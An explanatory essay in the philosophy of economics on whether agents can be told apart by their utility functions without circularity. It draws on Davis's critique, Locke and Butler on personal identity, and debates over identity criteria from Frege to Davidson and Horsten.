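# Can agents be told apart by their utility functions without circularity?

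## What does it mean to tell agents apart by their utility functions?

In economics and decision theory, an agent is whatever a model treats as having preferences and making choices. Usually the agent is a person, but economists also apply the word to households, firms, governments and sometimes parts of a person. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the numbers match the agent's ranking of the outcomes. Standard theory includes little else about an agent, so one might also use utility functions to tell agents apart, counting two agents if there are two functions and one if there is only one. The philosopher of economics John B. Davis (2001) argues in *Agent Identity in Economics* that standard theory does this and that it is circular, because preferences must already belong to a particular agent before they can single that agent out.

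Rubinstein's (2012) graduate textbook, *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory: The Economic Agent*, lists name, age, gender, personal history, brain structure and emotional state as features one might expect a description of an agent to include. Most economic theory leaves all of these out and specifies only the agent's attitude towards the items in some relevant set. The agent may then be a nation, a family or a parliament, or one of several agents into which the modeller divides a single individual. Rubinstein cautions that assumptions that are reasonable for a person may not be reasonable for a group, because it is much less clear what a group's will is when its members want different things.

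### Preference orderings and the numbers that represent them

Suppose an agent is comparing three holidays: a week at the sea, a week in the mountains and a week at home. Write x ≽ y for "the agent finds x at least as good as y". The relation ≽ is a preference ordering if it satisfies two conditions:

- Completeness: for any outcomes x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.
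- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Three outcomes allow thirteen such orderings. Six have no ties, six have two outcomes tied with the third above or below them, and one has all three tied.

Many people, at least when answering a questionnaire, do not meet these conditions and so do not have a preference ordering in the strict sense. Rubinstein asked students to compare nine travel packages, described by city, price, food and lodging, with one question for each of the thirty-six pairs. Of the 458 who answered, only 57 gave answers free of intransitivity, and the median number of intransitive triples was seven. Some of the intransitivity came from pairs of packages that were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. A theory that identifies agents by their preference orderings therefore describes agents whose preferences are more consistent than most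 people's.

A utility function U represents a preference ordering when U(x) ≥ U(y) holds exactly when the agent ranks x at least as high as y (x ≽ y). If the agent ranks sea above mountains above home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, pictures an agent who lists the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally ranked ones on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function. The numbers do not measure pleasure or usefulness, and the agent is not trying to get more of them.

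An ordinal utility function, which carries information only about order, is therefore unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation. If U represents the ordering and f is strictly increasing, then U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when f(U(x)) ≥ f(U(y)), so f(U) represents the ordering too. Conversely, if U and V represent the same ordering, we can define a function f on the values of U by f(U(x)) = V(x). This function is well defined because the agent is indifferent between outcomes with equal U, so they also have equal V. It is strictly increasing because the agent prefers outcomes with higher U, so they also have higher V.

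Some preference orderings cannot be represented by any utility function. In Hausman's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties, and both features vary continuously. Given one slow and one fast car at each level of efficiency, Helen prefers the fast one, so a utility function would have to give it a higher number, leaving a gap between the two. Gaps at different levels could not overlap, because Helen prefers even the slow car at a higher level to the fast car at a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more levels of efficiency than rational numbers. Yet Helen's preferences are complete and transitive. If having a utility function were what made something an agent, she would not be one. This is a reason to treat the ordering as basic and the function as a convenient way of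 writing it down that is available in most cases.

Utility numbers carry more information when outcomes depend on chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, considered preferences over lotteries, which are prospects that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If an agent's preferences over lotteries meet certain further conditions, some utility function represents them by expected value, so that the utility of a lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The main extra condition is independence, which requires that if two lotteries differ in a single prize, the agent's preference between the lotteries matches its preference between those prizes.

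Such a function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a is positive. If the sea has utility 1 and home has utility 0, the utility of the mountains is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a lottery that gives the sea with probability p and home otherwise. The following table gives this function when p is 0.9, a rescaled version of it and its square, along with the expected value that each assigns to a lottery with an 85 per cent chance of the sea and a 15 per cent chance of home.

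| | u | 40u + 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Mountains | 0.9 | 56 | 0.81 |
| Home | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Lottery (expected value) | 0.85 | 54 | 0.85 |

All three columns rank the holidays in the same order. The first two also rank the mountains above the lottery, as they should for this agent, but the third ranks the lottery higher. Squaring the utilities preserves the order of the sure outcomes but misrepresents the agent's attitude to risk. Hausman compares the remaining freedom in choosing a utility function to the choice between the centigrade and Fahrenheit scales, where only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

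Two people who both rank sea above mountains above home may thus have the same preferences over holidays but different preferences over lotteries, for example because one is indifferent at p = 0.9 and the other at p = 0.2. Whether their utility functions differ depends on which set of alternatives the theorist is considering.

"Same utility function" therefore has to mean "same preferences". If it meant the same assignment of numbers, a single agent who ranks the three holidays would have infinitely many utility functions, and the rule "two functions, two agents" would count that one agent as infinitely many. The proposal is then that A and B are the same agent if and only if, for all alternatives x and y in a common set, A finds x at least as good as y exactly when B does.

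### Agency, distinctness and persistence

That proposal addresses only one of several questions that writers on agents easily confuse. A more basic question is what makes something an agent at all. Davis defines agency as the power to initiate and bring about events. A decision theorist might instead say that an agent is anything with a preference ordering. The two definitions are not equivalent, since, as Rubinstein points out, a person may have preferences among the paintings of the masters and never make a decision that depends on them.

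Even if having preferences makes something an agent, it does not follow that a difference in preferences is what makes two agents distinct. Every physical body has a mass, but nobody counts bodies by counting masses, because two bodies can have the same mass. The question of individuation is what makes agents distinct from one another at a given time, and therefore countable. This is separate from re-identification, which asks what makes an agent today the same one as an agent last year. Someone might hold that two conflicting preference orderings at noon today must belong to two agents and still allow that one agent can have a new ordering by tomorrow.

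An economist can ask three separate questions about a married couple's household. The first is whether the household is an agent or just a place where two people live. If it is an agent, the second question is whether it is the only one or the spouses are agents too. If the couple's spending changes completely when a child is born, the third question is whether the same household now wants different things or a new agent has replaced it.

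Davis borrows the distinction between individuating and re-identifying from philosophical work on personal identity, and he notes that the two fields use it differently. Philosophers who ask whether a person would survive teleportation generally take for granted whose survival is at stake, so they seldom worry about where agency is located. Economists also tend to take the location of agency for granted, because they assume that individual people are automatically agents, but Davis thinks they are not entitled to this assumption. For example, an economist who describes one person as delegating a decision to another has already assumed that the first is an independent agent with authority to delegate. In a later chapter, *The "Homo economicus" Conception of the Individual*, Davis (2012) calls the study of how economic theories settle such questions the "identity criteria approach", and suggests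 extending it from individual people to families, firms and governments. A criterion of identity is a principle stating when x and y, both of a given kind, are the same one.

A preference ordering could answer all of these questions, but its answer is hardest to accept when we ask whether an agent remains the same over time. Economists ordinarily assume that preferences are stable, though Hausman observes that changing them is not irrational. A person who has always chosen the sea and comes to love the mountains has changed her mind. But if her preference ordering makes her the agent she is, a different agent has replaced her.

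### From Jevons to Samuelson

Early utility theorists did not need a preference ordering to tell people apart. William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of neoclassical economics, based the theory on feeling. He wrote in 1866 that an object is useful when it gives pleasure to the senses now or when someone foresees that it will. In *The theory of political economy* (1871), he described maximising pleasure as the problem of economics. The philosopher and economist Don Ross explains in *The Economic Agent* (2012) that Jevons confined economics to people's "lower" wants, which are largely material and private, and did not think people should put them first. But these wants still belonged to a human being with a body, who sorted and ranked goods by the bodily sensations they produced. Ross therefore finds in Jevons and his contemporary Léon Walras an implicit one-to-one match between agents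 and human organisms, which means that agents could be counted by counting bodies.

Jevons relied little on utility to tell one person from another. Levy and Peart (2016), in a paper on the removal of psychology from economics, quote him as writing that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that nobody could ever discover this if the difference ran in the same ratio in every direction. In modern terms, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a thousand is a positive affine transformation, which leaves every preference unchanged. Jevons still had no doubt that there were two minds. He could treat them as inscrutable to each other because he had other ways to tell whose they were.

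Later economists gradually gave up those means. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto started from indifference curves, lines joining combinations of goods between which a consumer is indifferent, without measuring the pleasure behind them. Pareto wrote that the individual could disappear, so long as he left a photograph of his tastes. In the 1930s and 1940s, John Hicks, Roy Allen and Paul Samuelson completed what historians call the ordinalist revolution, after which the theory used only the order in which a consumer ranked the alternatives and left out the consumer's inner sensations.

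Samuelson went furthest, with the method now known as revealed preference. Its basic idea is that if someone chooses x when she could have had y, she shows that she finds x at least as good as y. Given enough choices that meet consistency conditions economists have since made precise, one can construct a complete and transitive ordering and a utility function that represents it. Samuelson hoped this would free the theory of consumer choice from unobservable states of mind. Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows what the chooser believes. Romeo takes poison when he could still elope with Juliet, but he does so because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping.

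Historians and philosophers disagree about why Samuelson wanted this. Hausman attributes it to the empiricism of the 1930s, which made talk of subjective preferences suspect. Ross accepts that influence but thinks economists' older wish for a social science that did not rest on individual psychology mattered at least as much. On Ross's reading, Samuelson's mathematics has no real role for an agent. It starts with observable aggregate demand and derives an ordering from it if the demand has the right properties. The economist need not explain what keeps the ordering stable, whether individual psychology or something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson's radical proposal, and an ordinal but psychological understanding of preference now appears to dominate, although philosophers still dispute whether economists mean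 by "preference" the everyday mental state or a separate theoretical concept.

The agent returned to economic theory after the war, partly because game theory needed players with differing aims. Ross describes the agent in current usage as a "reference point" for ascribing a utility function, an entry in an index that an economist draws up for a particular analysis. The entry may stand for a group of neurons or a statistically typical household, and much macroeconomics since the 1970s has used a single "representative" agent for a country's whole population. The general equilibrium theory of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, a model of all markets clearing together, requires participants who rank every possible state of the world and never revise the ranking. If such participants are identical to their utility functions, a changed function means a different agent, and Ross regards this as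 an excellent reason not to identify them with people. In his view, nothing in the theory after Samuelson required the agent to be a human organism, though many economists went on picturing it as one.

Davis (2014), in *Bounded Rationality and Bounded Individuality*, accepts much of this description but draws a less optimistic conclusion. Davis points out that a utility function can describe a person, a firm, a nation, an animal or a computer algorithm equally well, so it doesn't show what sort of thing has the preferences. Jevons could have pointed to a body, but an economist who has only the preference ordering must identify the agent either in some other way or by the ordering itself.

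## Why is the definition said to be circular?

Davis has argued for more than twenty years that identifying agents by their preference orderings is circular. The versions of his argument share four steps:

1. An individual is distinct from other individuals because it has its own preferences.
2. Preferences are an individual's own if they belong to that individual and not to another.
3. Preferences can belong to one individual and not to another only if the two are already distinct.
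4. Having its own preferences therefore presupposes that an individual is distinct, and cannot explain why it is.

The argument is about which fact explains the other, not about whether people are distinct or have preferences. Every car in a car park has its own engine, but nobody could use that fact to tell the cars apart, because it is true of all of them. The serial numbers on the engines would work, because one can list them without mentioning any cars.

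Step 1 is Davis's interpretation, since economists seldom state a definition of the individual. In *Identity*, Davis (2013) concedes that standard economics does not use the concept of personal identity, but thinks it fair to say that the field identifies individuals with their utility functions. He also explains that the word "own" matters because economists would still count two people with identical preferences as two, since each set of preferences would be somebody's own. The rule that agents with the same ranking are the same agent would count only one. So economists who count two are relying on who has the preferences, and Davis argues that this reliance is circular.

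The usual notation also presupposes the agents. A textbook model of an economy assigns an ordering ≽ᵢ to each agent i, where i runs from 1 to n. This is a function from agents to orderings, so one has to specify the agents before defining it. If agents 3 and 7 receive the same ordering, nobody could recover the list of agents from the orderings. Davis accordingly describes having an "own" set of preferences as a formal procedure that attaches information about rankings to whatever the economist has decided to call an individual.

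Davis (2016), in *Economics, Neuroeconomics, and the Problem of Identity*, argues that economics is a causal science. Most economists believe that individuals act as independent causes, and many deny that groups do. To defend these claims, they must be able to show what makes individuals distinct, or they risk inventing causes that do not exist. This is his answer to economists who might say that every model has to start from something, and that a list of agents is a harmless place to start.

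Davis also describes a non-circular procedure, in which one starts with a set of properties that can be described without presupposing anything that has them, and ascribes identity to the set only after finding that it functions as a single thing. His example is Ronald Coase's 1937 theory of the firm. Coase identified a kind of exchange that happens outside the market, as when a manager moves a worker from one department to another, and that has different effects from market exchange. A firm is then a region of the economy in which exchange takes this form. One could count firms this way by looking for the places where goods pass from one group of people to another only by sale.

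### The model in Locke, Butler and Hume

Davis (2003) modeled his argument in *The Theory of the Individual in Economics* on an older dispute about what makes someone the same person over time. He begins with John Locke, who wrote in 1694 that a self remains the same "as far as the same consciousness can extend to actions past". Philosophers usually read this as a memory criterion, under which a woman today is the person who spent a week at the sea last year if and only if she can remember it.

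Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that consciousness of personal identity presupposes personal identity and so cannot constitute it. The objection is clearer if we distinguish remembering from seeming to remember. The woman may have a vivid impression of a week at the sea that she knows only from a friend's stories. We say she does not really remember it, because she was not the person who was there. We cannot tell which of her apparent memories are genuine without already knowing which past person she was, which is what the criterion was meant to settle.

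David Hume challenged the idea of a self on different grounds in 1739. When he looked into himself, he found particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain, but never a self that had them. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions, which follow one another so quickly that we mistake them for one continuing thing.

Luchini and Teschl (2005) explain in *Is There Personal Identity in Economics?* how Davis's 2003 book carried this dispute over to economics. Locke believed in a self over and above its separate states of consciousness. Davis thinks economists similarly treat the utility function as something over and above separate preferences, representing the unity of the person who has them. If economists then agree with Hume that only a collection of preferences exists, nothing makes it the collection of one individual. If they instead insist that preferences need a self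 to belong to, Butler's objection applies, because if the self makes the preferences a person's own, they cannot also make her the self she is.

Luchini and Teschl doubt the parallel with Hume. Hume thought that a principle of association links one perception to another, but economic theory has no such link between preferences. This is a fair criticism of Davis's history, but it does not help the economist, who has even less than Hume did to connect a person's preferences. Luchini and Teschl also object to Davis's search for something unchanging in a person, and Davis disputes this in his *Response to Stéphane Luchini and Miriam Teschl* (2005).

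Locke, Butler and Hume were writing about persistence over time, and Davis first used them for the same purpose. In his 2003 chapter on Locke, he provisionally grants that economic individuals are distinct and asks whether one can be re-identified. His later versions of the argument concern individuation at a single time. This change does not weaken the argument, because the circularity arises from the same relation in both cases, that of belonging to one person. Butler asked whether a past experience and a present memory are related in this way, and Davis later asked whether several present preferences are.

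The 2003 book also contains a smaller circularity. Some economists explain how a person with conflicting aims can act as one agent by comparing the person to a firm, in which specialists cooperate for mutual advantage. But economists had treated the firm as a single agent by analogy with a person, so they cannot also use the firm to explain how a person acts as one agent.

### From preferences to characteristics in general

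*The Individual in Recent Economics* (Davis, 2008) divides theories of the individual into internalist and externalist ones, and its abstract describes the standard view of the individual as circular. In *Neuroeconomics* (2010), Davis defines internalist theories as those that describe individuals strictly by their own characteristics, excluding any they have through relationships with others. He argues that all such definitions of the individual are circular, whether the characteristics are preferences or something else.

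The charge of circularity therefore also applies to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It replaces the utility function with a more realistic value function but still assigns one function to each person. Researchers who scan such a person's brain have not shown that they are studying one agent either. Different structures in the brain might produce different selves, and Davis thinks it is a mistake to infer a single agent from a single body. He contrasts this work with Ross's theory, in which parts of the brain come to function as one individual partly through dealings with other people.

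By 2016 Davis had become more lenient towards prospect theory. He allowed that one could tell decision-makers apart by their bodies without circularity, because a reference point implies a location and a location implies a body, though he still objected that one body might contain several selves. His concession shows that a definition can use a possessive such as "her own" without being circular. We can say that two people are distinct because each has her own body, since we can count bodies without first counting people. We can say the same of preferences only if we can distinguish one set of preferences from another without mentioning the people who hold them.

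### Affirming the consequent

In 2024 Davis added a charge of a different kind. In *The Untenability of the Unembedded Homo economicus* (2024), he argues that economists commit a fallacy when they believe that *Homo economicus*, the rational individual of standard theory, identifies real individuals. The chapter belongs to *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics*, a book in which Davis defends a view of individuals as shaped by their social circumstances. The fallacy is affirming the consequent, in which someone argues from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". If it has snowed, the roof is white, but a white roof may only have been painted. Applied to agents, the inference would run as follows:

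1. If something is a distinct individual with well-ordered preferences, a utility function represents its preferences.
2. A utility function represents the preferences we ascribe to this thing.
3. Therefore this thing is a distinct individual.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a married couple always agree about holidays. A utility function then represents the household's bookings, but it does not follow that the household is a third individual.

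The mistake lies in the unsupported step from a well-ordered ranking to one distinct individual, not in the mathematics. In *Bounded Rationality and Bounded Individuality*, Davis traces the standard conception to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy their axioms. The converse also holds. In the ordinal case, this is because "at least as great as" is complete and transitive among numbers, so any ranking that numbers represent is complete and transitive too. An economist may therefore validly infer a well-ordered ranking from a utility function.

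Davis thinks that in standard theory, being an individual and having consistent preferences imply each other. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with B, she will pay a little to exchange it for A, then a little more to exchange A for C, and again to exchange C for B. She now has B again but less money, and a trader could repeat this until she had none left. Davis concludes that an inconsistent chooser does not exist as an individual in the standard theory. If so, most of the students who compared Rubinstein's travel packages were not individuals, which is a good reason to reject the link between consistency and individuality.

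Davis's charges of circularity and affirming the consequent cannot both apply to a single inference. A circular argument is valid because it assumes its conclusion, whereas an argument that affirms the consequent is invalid. The two charges work better as a dilemma. If an economist stipulates that an individual is whatever has a utility function, the inference is valid, but the couple's household becomes an individual by definition and the economist learns nothing about how many individuals there are. Without that stipulation, the conclusion would be informative, but it does not follow. A good fit could still be evidence of a single individual, provided that groups of people would seldom produce a good fit.

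### Preferences without an owner

Defenders of Locke found a way to answer Butler, and it suggests a way to answer Davis. In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory, a concept like memory except that it leaves open whose experience the person remembers. A woman quasi-remembers a week at the sea if three conditions hold:

- She seems to remember it from the inside.
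- Somebody or other experienced it.
- That experience caused her apparent memory in the right way.

Suppose surgeons could copy the memory trace of Ann's week at the sea into Ben's brain. Ben would quasi-remember Ann's holiday, although he was never there. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the person who quasi-remembers an experience is the one who had it. A follower of Locke can now state the criterion in terms of quasi-memory, which does not presuppose that they are the same person. The woman with the friend's stories fails the test because no experience of the week caused her impression in the right way, so we no longer have to say she fails because she was someone else.

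A criterion can still fail after the circularity is removed. If the surgeons copied the trace into both Ben and Carol, each would quasi-remember Ann's week, but Ben and Carol would still be two people and so could not both be Ann. Followers of Locke have to add a condition for such cases, for example that no one else has an equally good connection to the past person.

The counterpart for economics is a preference ordering that we describe without mentioning anyone who has it. Ignoring ties, the ranking of sea above mountains above home is a set of ordered pairs:

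{(sea, mountains), (mountains, home), (sea, home)}

A ranking can be written as a set of ordered pairs, where the first member of each pair ranks above the second. One can check that this set is complete and transitive without knowing whose ranking it is. Two such sets differ if some pair belongs to only one of them, which can also be checked without referring to any agent. Steps 2 and 3 of Davis's argument depended on the word "own", so they no longer apply.

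But a set of pairs is an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone ranks holidays that way, so we need actual states in the world to find agents. We can say, by analogy with quasi-memory, that a quasi-preference for the sea over the mountains occurs whenever some state tends to bring about a choice of the sea when both are available. This definition doesn't specify whose state it is.

Suppose that six quasi-preferences occur at noon today, one in each direction for each pair of holidays. They are for sea over mountains, mountains over sea, mountains over home, home over mountains, sea over home and home over sea. No single consistent ranking contains them all, so the rule "different orderings, different agents" requires at least two agents. If each agent has a complete ranking without ties, there are exactly two. But there are three ways to divide the six quasi-preferences between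 them:

| | One agent's ranking | The other agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First division | Sea, mountains, home | Home, mountains, sea |
| Second division | Sea, home, mountains | Mountains, home, sea |
| Third division | Mountains, sea, home | Home, sea, mountains |

Every ranking in the table is complete and transitive, so we cannot use those conditions to tell which division is correct. Nobody likes the mountains best in the first division, and nobody likes home best in the second. To choose between them, we need to know which quasi-preferences belong to the same agent, and we had been relying on the word "own" to specify this.

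Shoemaker could rely on a causal connection, since an earlier experience produces a later apparent memory. A preference for the sea over the mountains does not normally produce a preference for the mountains over home. Transitivity relates the contents of preferences, and it would hold just as well between preferences held by different people. Luchini and Teschl's remark that economics has no principle of association is therefore more damaging here than it was to Davis's reading of Hume. One might supply a connection, for instance by grouping quasi-preferences that jointly guide the same choices, but that connection would be a fact about causes, not about the orderings.

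The difficulty is worse if Ann and Ben both rank sea above mountains above home. There are again six quasi-preferences, but only three kinds, each occurring twice. Counting the kinds gives only one agent. To get two, we have to distinguish Ann's quasi-preferences from Ben's by when, where or in which body they occur. So the repair removes Davis's circle, but it does not explain how preferences combine into one agent or why two agents with the same ranking are distinct.

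### Number and Robinson's circle

Davis has another complaint that does not depend on the word "own". In *Social Identity Strategies in Recent Economics* (2005), he observes that nothing in an objective function (the function an agent maximises) shows how many entities it describes, so economists must decide case by case whether it stands for a group, a single person or one of a person's different selves. He makes the same point in *Response to Alban Bouvier* (2005), where he calls the individuals of standard theory distinct in name only.

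A small calculation shows why he is right about the number of agents. Suppose a husband and wife each assign utilities to the three holidays and choose the one with the highest total.

| | Wife | Husband | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mountains | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are also a utility function, which ranks mountains above sea and sea above home. A single person could have exactly that function. An economist who sees only the numbers 3, 4 and 1 cannot tell whether they describe one person or a compromise between two. Describing the function without an owner does not change this.

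Davis argued in 2016 that because the procedure is circular, it cannot discriminate between the things to which economists apply it, and is therefore "largely meaningless". But circularity and the failure to discriminate are separate problems. A mass of ten kilograms may belong to one stone or to a pile of twenty, so we cannot count stones by weighing them, but this does not make the concept of mass circular or meaningless. Likewise, a utility function may correctly describe how a household chooses without showing how many agents live there.

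In *Identity Problems* (Wells and Davis 2012), an interview with Thomas Wells, Davis considers the reply that economists are only modelling rational choice, not saying what people are. He doubts that anyone who says this really believes economics has no connection to the world. He also asks why we should think that a model which fits every candidate for agency applies to any one of them in particular. This is a good objection to inferring from the model that people are the real agents, but not to using the model only to describe the choices of agents already identified by other means.

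The economist Joan Robinson made a different, older and better-known charge of circularity in *Economic Philosophy* (1962), where she called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and the evidence that goods have it is that people want to buy them. If an economist infers from a tourist's choice of the sea that she prefers it, and then explains the choice by that preference, the explanation adds no information beyond the choice itself. Robinson questions the evidence for the preference, whereas Davis asks who has it, so leaving out the possessive does not answer Robinson.

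Davis reports a related complaint about revealed preference, that economists choose axioms to fit the evidence of choice and then describe the evidence to fit the axioms. Followers of Milton Friedman reply that a model is a tool and may be circular as long as it predicts well. This defence works only if economists predict choices other than the ones they started from, because a preference that explains only the choice that revealed it predicts nothing. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that utility maximisation can be made to fit any set of events. If the tourist chooses the mountains the next day, an economist can always say that her tastes have changed.

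Explaining a choice by a preference is no longer circular once there is other evidence for the preference. In an example from Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that there is coffee at Starbucks but none in the office. We could test this explanation by putting a coffee machine in his office and seeing whether he stays. Further choices can also provide a test. If a tourist with stable tastes, who is never indifferent, chooses the sea over the mountains and the mountains over home, we can predict that she will choose the sea over home and check whether she does.

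However, this test works only if the same person makes all three choices. If one tourist chooses the sea over the mountains, a second chooses the mountains over home and a third chooses home over the sea, nobody is inconsistent. So an economist who avoids Robinson's circularity by looking at more choices has to establish whose choices they are without relying on the preference ordering they were supposed to reveal.

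## When does circularity spoil a criterion of identity?

Davis rejects any circular way of identifying agents. Philosophers disagree about whether circularity is a good enough reason to do so, partly because they disagree about what a criterion of identity is for. The idea of such a criterion goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1884 that if we use a symbol to stand for an object, we need a criterion for deciding whether something is that same object. He was thinking of numbers, which we can't point at or track.

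### Two forms of criterion

Frege started with directions, which are easier than numbers. The direction of line a is the same as the direction of line b if and only if a is parallel to b. He treated numbers in the same way. The number of knives on a table is the same as the number of forks if and only if the knives and forks can be paired off with none left over, which a waiter can check without counting either. Philosophers call criteria of this form level-two criteria:

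f(x) = f(y) if and only if R(x, y)

In Frege's example, x and y are lines, f(x) is the direction of x, and R is parallelism. Because R holds between lines, we can apply the criterion without first telling one direction from another.

A level-one criterion compares the things themselves:

x = y if and only if R(x, y)

The standard example comes from set theory, where sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. The set containing just 2 and 3 is therefore the set of prime numbers below 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity explains, not every criterion can be level-two. If we always compared things of one kind by means of another kind, we would face an infinite regress.

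A criterion of either form does not settle which things belong to the kind. Frege saw that his criterion for numbers does not settle whether the number five is Julius Caesar. Likewise, a criterion of identity for agents could settle whether agent A is the same agent as agent B, but not whether a household is an agent.

### What sameness is and how to tell

Carrara and Giaretta (2001), in *Four Basic Theses about Identity Criteria*, separate two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "criterion". The metaphysical question is what it is for a and b to be the same thing, and the epistemic question is how we can know that they are. Matching fingerprints are good evidence that the burglar is the gardener, but being the same person does not consist in having the same fingerprints.

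No criterion could answer every epistemic question, as Carrara and Giaretta show with an argument from the philosopher Lawrence Lombard. We can put any sentence, such as "there is life elsewhere in the galaxy", into a description like "the person who is Ann and is such that there is life elsewhere in the galaxy". This description fits only Ann if the sentence is true, and nobody if it is false. A method that could settle every identity statement about people would therefore settle whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy, and every other question too. So it is unreasonable to reject a criterion merely because it leaves some questions of identity undecided.

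The philosopher Leon Horsten (2010), in *Impredicative Identity Criteria*, takes the metaphysical question to be the basic one and sets four conditions for an acceptable criterion:

- R must be an equivalence relation. Everything must bear R to itself, R must hold in both directions if it holds in one, and if R holds between x and y and between y and z, it must hold between x and z. Identity has these properties, so a relation that always coincides with it must have them too.
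- The criterion must be true.
- It must be necessarily true, because it follows from the nature of the things in question.
- It must be informative, which means that it is not a truth of logic. "Things are identical if and only if they share all their properties" fails this condition.

Non-circularity is not on the list. Some philosophers, such as Peter Strawson, have insisted that we must be able to apply a criterion, but Horsten regards applicability as a virtue that acceptable criteria may lack. Carrara and Gaio do require non-circularity in *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria*, by which they mean that the condition for things of a kind K must not use the concept of K.

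Horsten acknowledges that his conditions are too weak for a different reason. Leitgeb (2013), in *Criteria of Identity: Strong and Wrong*, constructs criteria that are intuitively bad, although it is hard to say what is wrong with them on the metaphysical view. Litland (2024), in *Criteria of Identity*, gives a simple way to make one. He takes a correct criterion for persons and an obscure mathematical theorem, then declares that x and y are the same person if and only if they meet the original condition or the theorem is false. Since the theorem cannot be false, the new criterion is necessarily true whenever the old one is. But together with the fact that there are at least two people, the new criterion implies the theorem, which no account of persons should do.

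Litland's solution requires the criterion to be part of what it is to be a thing of that kind. This is a demanding standard for utility functions. Even if every agent happened to have a different ranking of outcomes, an economist would still have to argue that this follows from what it is to be an agent.

### Davidson's events and Quine's objection

The best-known dispute about circular criteria concerns events. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that events are particular things, like tables and people, and he asked when two descriptions pick out the same event. In one of his examples, someone on Earth poisons the water tank of a spaceship, and the traveller drinks from it on Mars and dies. Davidson thought that pouring the poison and killing the traveller were a single event, so the killing was over long before the traveller died.

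Davidson (1969), in *The Individuation of Events*, proposed that events which share all their causes and all their effects are one event, and that events which differ in any cause or effect are distinct. In symbols, for events x and y:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x if and only if z caused y) and (x caused z if and only if y caused z)

He admitted that this had "an air of circularity", but pointed out that no identity sign appears on the right-hand side. The problem is that "for every event z" covers x and y themselves. A criterion is impredicative if its condition refers to or quantifies over the things it is meant to distinguish.

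Suppose we want to know whether the explosion that woke Ann is the explosion that broke Ben's window. By Davidson's criterion, we have to ask whether they had the same causes. A spark caused each explosion, so we need to know whether it was the same spark. But sparks are events too, and to compare them we have to compare their effects, which include the explosions we started with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Events* explains the circularity similarly.

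W. V. Quine did not object to impredicativity in general. We can pick out the most typical Yale man by averaging measurements of all Yale men, including him. This is harmless because the Yale men are already distinct before we average. A criterion of identity cannot presuppose that the things it applies to are distinct, so Quine concluded that "we can define impredicatively but we cannot individuate impredicatively".

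In his 1985 reply to Quine, Davidson accepted the objection and abandoned his criterion in favor of Quine's proposal that events are identical if they occupy the same place at the same time. He had doubted this proposal in 1969 because a metal ball can grow warmer and rotate during the same minute, and the warming and the rotation seem to be two events. Many philosophers still regard the ball as a decisive counterexample. If they are right, Davidson gave up a criterion because it seemed circular and adopted a false one.

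### Horsten's defence

The criterion for sets is impredicative too, since the members of a set may themselves be sets. This causes no trouble in standard set theory because the comparisons always end. For example, to tell {∅} from {{∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, we compare their members, ∅ and {∅}. These differ because {∅} has a member and ∅ has none, so the original sets differ as well.

Horsten shows that comparisons between events sometimes end in the same way. The following table adapts his examples. Each letter stands for a description of an event, and two descriptions may fit the same event. Each event has only the causes and effects shown.

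| Causal facts | Are the events distinct? |
|---|---|
| A caused B | A and B are distinct, because B has a cause and A has none. |
| A caused B, and B caused A | We cannot tell. A and B have the same causes only if B and A are the same event. |
| A caused B, and C caused D | A and B are distinct, but we cannot tell whether A and C are. |

In the last case, the criterion is satisfied if A and C are one event and B and D are one event, and also if all four are distinct. The circularity therefore leaves us unable to use the criterion to choose between these two answers, but it does not produce a contradiction or a wrong answer.

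Horsten points out that this also depends on what we know. If we learned that A did not cause D, we could conclude that B and D are distinct, because A caused B but not D. If we knew, for every pair of descriptions, whether the first event caused the second, we could settle every question of identity from causal facts alone. Horsten concludes that the circularity is an obstacle to finding out whether events are identical but doesn't show that the criterion is mistaken. He also draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that an impredicative definition is objectionable only if we think of it as creating the thing it defines. If events exist independently of our criteria, there may be kinds of thing for which every correct criterion is circular.

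Horsten accepts that this defence has a limitation. Comparisons can end only when we reach an event that lacks causes or effects. If we count every possible arrangement of causes equally, such events become very rare as the number of events grows, and the proportion of arrangements in which the criterion settles every question of identity tends to zero. In practice, we often tell events apart by other means, such as by which happened first.

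De Clercq, Lam and Zhang (2014), in *Is There a Problem with the Causal Criterion of Event Identity?*, agree that Davidson's criterion is not viciously circular. They add that a closely related criterion, stated in terms of what would have happened in other circumstances, escapes the counterexamples to the original. But they recommend neither criterion, because neither can be applied to complex events if events combine freely into larger ones, as battles make up a war.

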